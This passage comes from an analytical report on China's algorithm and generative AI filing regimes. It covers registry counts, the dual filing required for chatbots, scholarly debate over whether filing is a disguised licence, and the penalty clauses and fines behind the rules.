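Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that filing gave the government direct access to companies' algorithms or code, as some observers had assumed it did, and other reporting supported their conclusion. Their evidence is a good guide to what the forms required in 2022, but blank forms don't show how fully companies answer or how closely officials read the answers. Sheehan and Du also cite a report that ByteDance employees at one meeting resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to the CAC.

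Sheehan and Du did not know what the self-assessment contained and thought it could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. According to Zhong Lun, which has prepared filings for clients, the report covers the algorithm's workflow, data, model and intervention strategies, then its risks and the measures to control them. Deep synthesis providers must add their arrangements for managing content, labelling it, correcting rumours and protecting users. Much of the report therefore describes how the company carries out its other duties under the rules. The authorities can use it to check compliance even if they cannot judge the model itself.

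Company discretion explains the brevity of the public entries more simply than official secrecy does. Companies draft the public text, and Liu notes that the Recommendation Provisions do not specify how much it must contain. A company can also meet its general disclosure duty under Article 16 in a few sentences, without revealing anything useful to competitors. Zhong Lun advises clients to follow existing industry practice and protect their trade secrets, so brief early entries are likely to lead to brief later ones. Liu proposes more disclosure for riskier algorithms, with a list of information that companies may withhold.

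The entries show what kinds of algorithm companies regard as covered by the rules. They include "security risk identification" algorithms, which find and deal with illegal content but do not make recommendations. Sheehan and Du see the registry mainly as a starting point for the CAC, because even a skeletal record shows officials what they do not know and gives them a structure for demanding more information.

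### How many algorithms are in the registry?

The CAC publishes deep synthesis algorithms separately from other recommendation algorithms, in batches. The available counts are therefore for different lists:

- **August 2022:** 30 algorithms in the first batch under the Recommendation Provisions.
- **April 2024:** 940 deep synthesis algorithms after five batches, according to Liu.
- **August 2024:** 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms after seven batches, and 448 other algorithms after eight, according to Wang and Yang.

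The deep synthesis list more than doubled in four months and has continued to grow. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) runs to a nineteenth batch, released on 30 October 2026, but gives no cumulative total.

These figures count filings, and the number of distinct technologies is probably lower because suppliers and their customers file separately. In August 2024 the deep synthesis list had about three providers for every technical supporter. Wang and Yang also cite a July 2024 policy in Guangzhou's Haizhu district that offered companies there up to 200,000 yuan for completing an algorithm filing. A rise in the count may therefore reflect subsidies and app store requirements as well as growth in the use of algorithms.

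### Why a chatbot needs two filings

Since 2023 China has also had a separate filing procedure for generative AI services, often called large-model filing. Article 17 of that year's interim measures on generative AI requires services that meet the same public opinion test to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms under the Recommendation Provisions. Its text contains no other filing requirement. Large-model filing probably grew out of the security assessment, since the assessment report is one of the main documents a company must submit.

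A public chatbot with its own model must file its algorithm in the algorithm registry and then take the whole service through the generative AI procedure. The algorithm filing is required because question-and-answer dialogue is on the list of deep synthesis technologies, and Article 17 requires it anyway. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination "dual filing". In their example of a product with a generative component, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm, only the search and ranking algorithms go through algorithm filing. This seems to conflict with Article 17 and with their own statement that generative algorithms must also be filed with the central CAC.

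Regulators examine generative AI services much more closely than algorithm filings. According to Guangzhou's guide, the company submits information on its training data, its data annotation rules, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its additional content filters, so officials can compare what the model produces with what users would see. The provincial internet regulator reviews the documents and tests the service, and the central CAC then does its own document and technical review. A service that fails the central review has to start again. The guide describes no comparable testing for an algorithm filing, which consists of forms and documents.

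A developer that builds its chatbot on someone else's filed model, for example through an API (a software connection to the model), registers the application with the local internet regulator. This registration does not require a security assessment report. The developer would still need its own algorithm filing as a provider, according to Zhong Lun's reading of the deep synthesis rule.

The generative AI register is growing quickly. By 28 February 2026 it had 796 filed services and 481 registered applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). By 31 October it had 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Under the same notice, live applications must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.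 A chatbot that meets the test may therefore have to show two numbers, one for its algorithm and one for its model, even though the CAC now takes both filings on the same website.

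## Is filing a licence in disguise, and what penalties stand behind the rules?

Chinese law distinguishes sharply between filing and licensing, though a developer that cannot get its app into a store without a filing number may see little difference. A central government department may require a filing if higher-level law gives it grounds, but it may not create a licence, and it may fine companies only up to a ceiling. These two limits probably explain why the Recommendation Provisions use filing and why their fines are so low, although this is an inference from the legal texts.

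### What a departmental rule may not do

Article 2 of the Administrative Licensing Law (2019 text) defines a licence as permission that an authority gives, after examining an application, to carry out a specific activity. The definition depends on what the authority does, so a procedure called "filing" can still be a licence.

A statute may create a licence. Where no statute exists, the State Council may do so by regulation or, if necessary, by decision. Under Article 16, a departmental rule may only fill in the details of a licence that higher-level law has created. Provincial governments, by contrast, may create a temporary licence for one year. If a department creates a licence anyway, Article 71 calls for its correction or revocation.

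Article 12 allows licences for activities that directly affect national security or public safety, so the State Council could presumably have created one for recommendation services, but the CAC and its partners could not do so by joint rule. The licence mentioned in Article 13 of the Recommendation Provisions is the existing permit for online news services, which providers must obtain "according to the law".

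The Cybersecurity Law does not supply the missing authority, since neither the 2016 text nor the amended one expressly requires anyone to file an algorithm or obtain approval for it.

The limit on fines comes from the Administrative Penalty Law, which leaves the ceiling to the State Council. The State Council set it in *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施〈中华人民共和国行政处罚法〉的通知* (2021), a notice on applying that law:

- If a statute or administrative regulation already fines the conduct, a departmental rule must stay within the range it sets.
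- If none does, the rule may set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, and no more than the statutory fine for similar violations.
- The ceiling rises to 200,000 yuan for harmful violations that concern people's life and health or financial security.
- Anything higher needs the State Council's approval.

The notice is dated 15 November 2021, the day before the CAC approved the Recommendation Provisions. The fine for failing to file ranges from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and its maximum equals the ordinary ceiling. The agencies could not have made the fine a much stronger deterrent without going to the State Council.

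### Four views of filing

Chinese scholars disagree about what kind of official act a filing is. Liu reviews four answers, each with a reasonable argument behind it:

- **Licence.** The company submits prescribed information, and the authority must confirm it. If an unfiled product cannot enter the market, the confirmation works as permission.
- **Official confirmation.** Filing does not change what the company may do, but the state publicly acknowledges that the company has met the requirements. Users can then rely on that acknowledgement.
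- **Notification.** The company tells the government what it is doing, and the authority must accept any submission that meets the requirements. The company stays responsible for any harm the algorithm causes.
- **Factual act.** The authority collects and archives information for later supervision. The filing itself has no direct effect on anyone's rights or duties.

The authority normally has 20 working days to decide on a licence, with a possible extension of 10, compared with 30 for a filing. An applicant refused a licence has a statutory right to seek administrative review or sue, and an authority that withdraws a valid licence in the public interest must compensate the holder for its losses. The Recommendation Provisions do not mention review or compensation. A licence disguised as a filing could therefore give officials the same control with fewer explicit duties to the company.

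Liu favours the fourth view. The test is whether an act directly produces a legal effect, and Liu argues that algorithm filing does not, because officials only gather information and check its form. Liu considers this check too slight to count as official confirmation, and notification too narrow a description, since filing also helps regulators trace and supervise an algorithm throughout its life. Liu adds that a licence would create a barrier to entry and hold back the technology. This is a reason not to license algorithms, but it is not evidence of what the present system does.

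Liu's proposals for reform do not fit this view well. They include strict review and firm approval before launch, and an outright "algorithm licence" for uses such as making films with generative AI. An approval that decides whether a service may launch affects the company's rights. Liu also cites Articles 24 and 25 as support for prior review, although Article 24 lets companies file after launch.

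Wang Youhai (2023) rejects the factual-act view in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of administrative filing in general. Wang argues that a duty to file has a legal effect even if the authority merely archives the form, because it binds the company to keep meeting the filing requirements. Wang still distinguishes filing from licensing, which prohibits an activity until the authority permits it, because a company that must file remains free to carry out the activity it reports.

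Under Wang's test, the wording of the Recommendation Provisions clearly suggests that filing is not a licence. The company may operate before it files, and the authority may refuse a filing only if the materials are incomplete. Wang would call this notification-type filing, which takes place after the activity begins and is checked only for form. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an article on generative AI, similarly proposes confirming the authority's duties as receiving materials and reviewing procedure.

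Article 33 gives some support to the view that filing is a licence in disguise. If a company obtains its filing by hiding facts or submitting false materials, the authority must revoke it, much as it would revoke a licence obtained by fraud. But the article does not require the service to close. It also provides for a warning or public criticism and, in serious cases, a suspension of information updates and a fine.

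Ordinary algorithm filing, as the rule sets it out, is therefore best described as notification. Whether the agencies had the power to require it is a separate question. Wang argues that even notification-type filing needs a basis in a statute or regulation, because reporting is an obligation. Some scholars disagree because filing does not affect a company's substantive rights. Government practice is closer to their position. According to figures Wang cites, departmental rules created about three-fifths of the filing requirements that State Council bodies administer, while statutes and administrative regulations created only 22%. The algorithm registry may have a weak legal basis, but that would not make it unusual among filing requirements.

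### The stricter practice for generative AI

Generative AI changes the answer because officials test many services before launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how two prominent researchers reached nearly opposite conclusions about this system. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many AI firms did not need a licence and only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing and withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

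Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor, reviewed official documents and spoke to several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024. The lawyers called ordinary algorithm filing relatively easy and largely a formality. For large-model filing, however, a company might have to retune its model several times before the official test results satisfied the CAC. Everyone interviewed expected the tests to focus on the content a model produced.

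A company could not strictly fail, because it could adjust the model and try again, but it could spend a long time doing so. The government did not publish unsuccessful filings, so the published numbers cannot be used to work out how often this happened. By August 2024, 190 models had completed the process. The news outlet 36Kr had estimated in May that about 45% of China's 305 models had registered, but research institutions had built 60 of them and may never have meant to offer those to the public.

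Bit Wise's sources disagreed on who started the process and whether provincial offices ran their own tests, but agreed that regulators could keep a public service offline. Guangzhou's guide also describes official testing, so the evidence does not rest on anonymous interviews alone.

By Wang's criteria, large-model filing is in substance a licence, because the authority examines the service itself before launch. Wang thinks the government should either abolish such filings or openly make them licences. Sheehan's description fits a company launching its own public chatbot, while Zhang's description is closer to the lighter registration now open to developers that build on a model someone else has filed.

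Large-model filing is therefore more open than the algorithm registry to the objection that a department has created a licence. Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI measures does not mention approval. Even if it did, the measures are a departmental rule, and the Licensing Law does not allow departmental rules to create licences. To answer this objection, the CAC would need to find an existing licence in higher-level law, or show that its testing only checks compliance with duties that already bind the provider. The second argument is hard to accept if a provider must wait for the result before launching.

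### Which penalties apply?

The Recommendation Provisions have three penalty clauses, and the amounts depend on which one applies.

Article 31 sets the penalties for breaching the duty to file, along with the duties on internal management systems, user tags, disclosure, the option to switch off recommendations and several other matters. If a statute or administrative regulation provides a penalty, the regulator must use it. Otherwise, the regulator gives a warning or public criticism and orders the company to correct the problem by a deadline. It suspends information updates and imposes the fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if the company refuses or the case is serious. The Cybersecurity Law has no filing duty and therefore no fine for breaching one, so Article 31's own penalties are likely to apply to an unfiled recommendation algorithm.

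It is unclear whether departmental rules can lawfully create the power to suspend updates. Where no higher law applies, Article 13 of the Administrative Penalty Law lets such rules create warnings, notices of criticism and fines, and a suspension is none of these. The agencies could call it a corrective measure, but the State Council told drafters in its 2021 notice not to disguise penalties as other management measures.

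Article 32 sets no fine of its own. Regulators must apply other laws, regulations and departmental rules to breaches of the duties it covers, which include removing unlawful content, protecting minors and couriers, and carrying out security assessments. A platform that leaves unlawful content online therefore faces the Cybersecurity Law's penalties. When the legislature raised those penalties, the higher amounts applied to recommendation services without any change to the recommendation rules.

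Article 33 covers filings obtained by deception, with the same range of fines as Article 31.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions have no fine of their own either. Article 22, in the CYRILLA translation, requires penalties under relevant laws and administrative regulations, with heavier ones for serious consequences. It does not mention departmental rules such as the Recommendation Provisions, which makes the penalty for not filing unclear. A face-swapping app that fails to file could probably still be penalised under Article 31 of the Recommendation Provisions, which cover generative algorithms. But Article 31 applies to recommendation service providers, and a technical supporter that only sells a model to other businesses may not be one. In that case, it would have to file under the Deep Synthesis Provisions but would face no obvious fine for failing to do so.

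The table compares the main fines on companies, using Toner and colleagues for the rule, DigiChina for the 2016 Law and CSET for the amended Law.

| Breach | Fine before 2026 | Fine since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to file a recommendation algorithm (Recommendation Provisions, 31) | 10,000–100,000 yuan after refusal to correct or in serious cases | Unchanged |
| Leaving unlawful content online (the Law, 68, now 69) | 100,000–500,000 yuan after refusal or in serious cases | 50,000–500,000 yuan possible at once; 500,000–2 million after refusal or in serious cases; 2–10 million for exceptionally severe impact or consequences |
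| Failing to require real identities (the Law, 61, now 64) | 50,000–500,000 yuan after refusal or in serious cases | Unchanged |
| Neglecting general network security duties (the Law, 59, now 61) | 10,000–100,000 yuan after refusal or if harm results | 10,000–50,000 yuan possible at once; 50,000–500,000 after refusal or if harm results; up to 10 million for the gravest consequences |

The maximum fine for leaving unlawful content online has risen from five times the maximum for failing to file to a hundred times. The amendment also lets regulators fine a platform without first giving it a chance to correct the problem, and punish it for failing to report the content as well as for failing to remove it. Responsible managers face personal fines of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan in serious cases and up to 1 million in the worst, whereas Article 31 has no personal fines.

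Suppose the short-video app with the fake bank clip has never filed its feed algorithm and leaves the clip up after learning the story is false. The regulator would normally respond to the missing filing with a warning and a deadline, and the company could avoid a fine by filing in time. Assuming a statute prohibits the false report, the regulator could fine the company up to 500,000 yuan straight away for leaving the clip up. In a serious case, it could also close the app. A company with limited staff would have good reason to assign them to content moderation first.

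The amendment did not strengthen every penalty behind the rules. Article 69 of the 2016 Law imposed fines on operators that obstructed official inspections, but the amended chapter on penalties has no matching clause. If a recommendation provider refuses to cooperate with an inspection, any penalty under Article 32 must now come from other legislation that covers the refusal.

### Enforcement and the planned AI law

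There is no known published penalty from 2025 or 2026 for failing to file an algorithm. This is weak evidence that regulators ignore the duty, because a company that files after a warning need not pay a fine, and the warning may never become public. The State Council's 2021 notice also calls on authorities to make full use of the rule that lets them waive punishment for a first violation if its consequences are minor and the offender corrects it promptly. App stores that reject unfiled deep synthesis apps probably do more to make companies comply than a fine of at most 100,000 yuan.

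A national AI law could give filing the statutory basis it lacks, but the law is still only planned. The closest available model is a draft law that a group of scholars published in March 2024, not a government bill. Its Article 53, which Liu quotes, would require providers of "critical AI" to file on a national platform within seven working days of learning that the authorities have put them in that category. The authority would then have 30 working days to accept the filing or ask for more material.

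That article would put filing into statute without making it a licence, since it gives the authority no express power to reject a complete filing. It would not clearly preserve the present registry. For other AI products, the draft recognises filing duties imposed by "laws and regulations" (*falü fagui*), which in Chinese legislation usually excludes departmental rules. If a company's system did not count as critical, its duty to file could still depend on the CAC's own rules.
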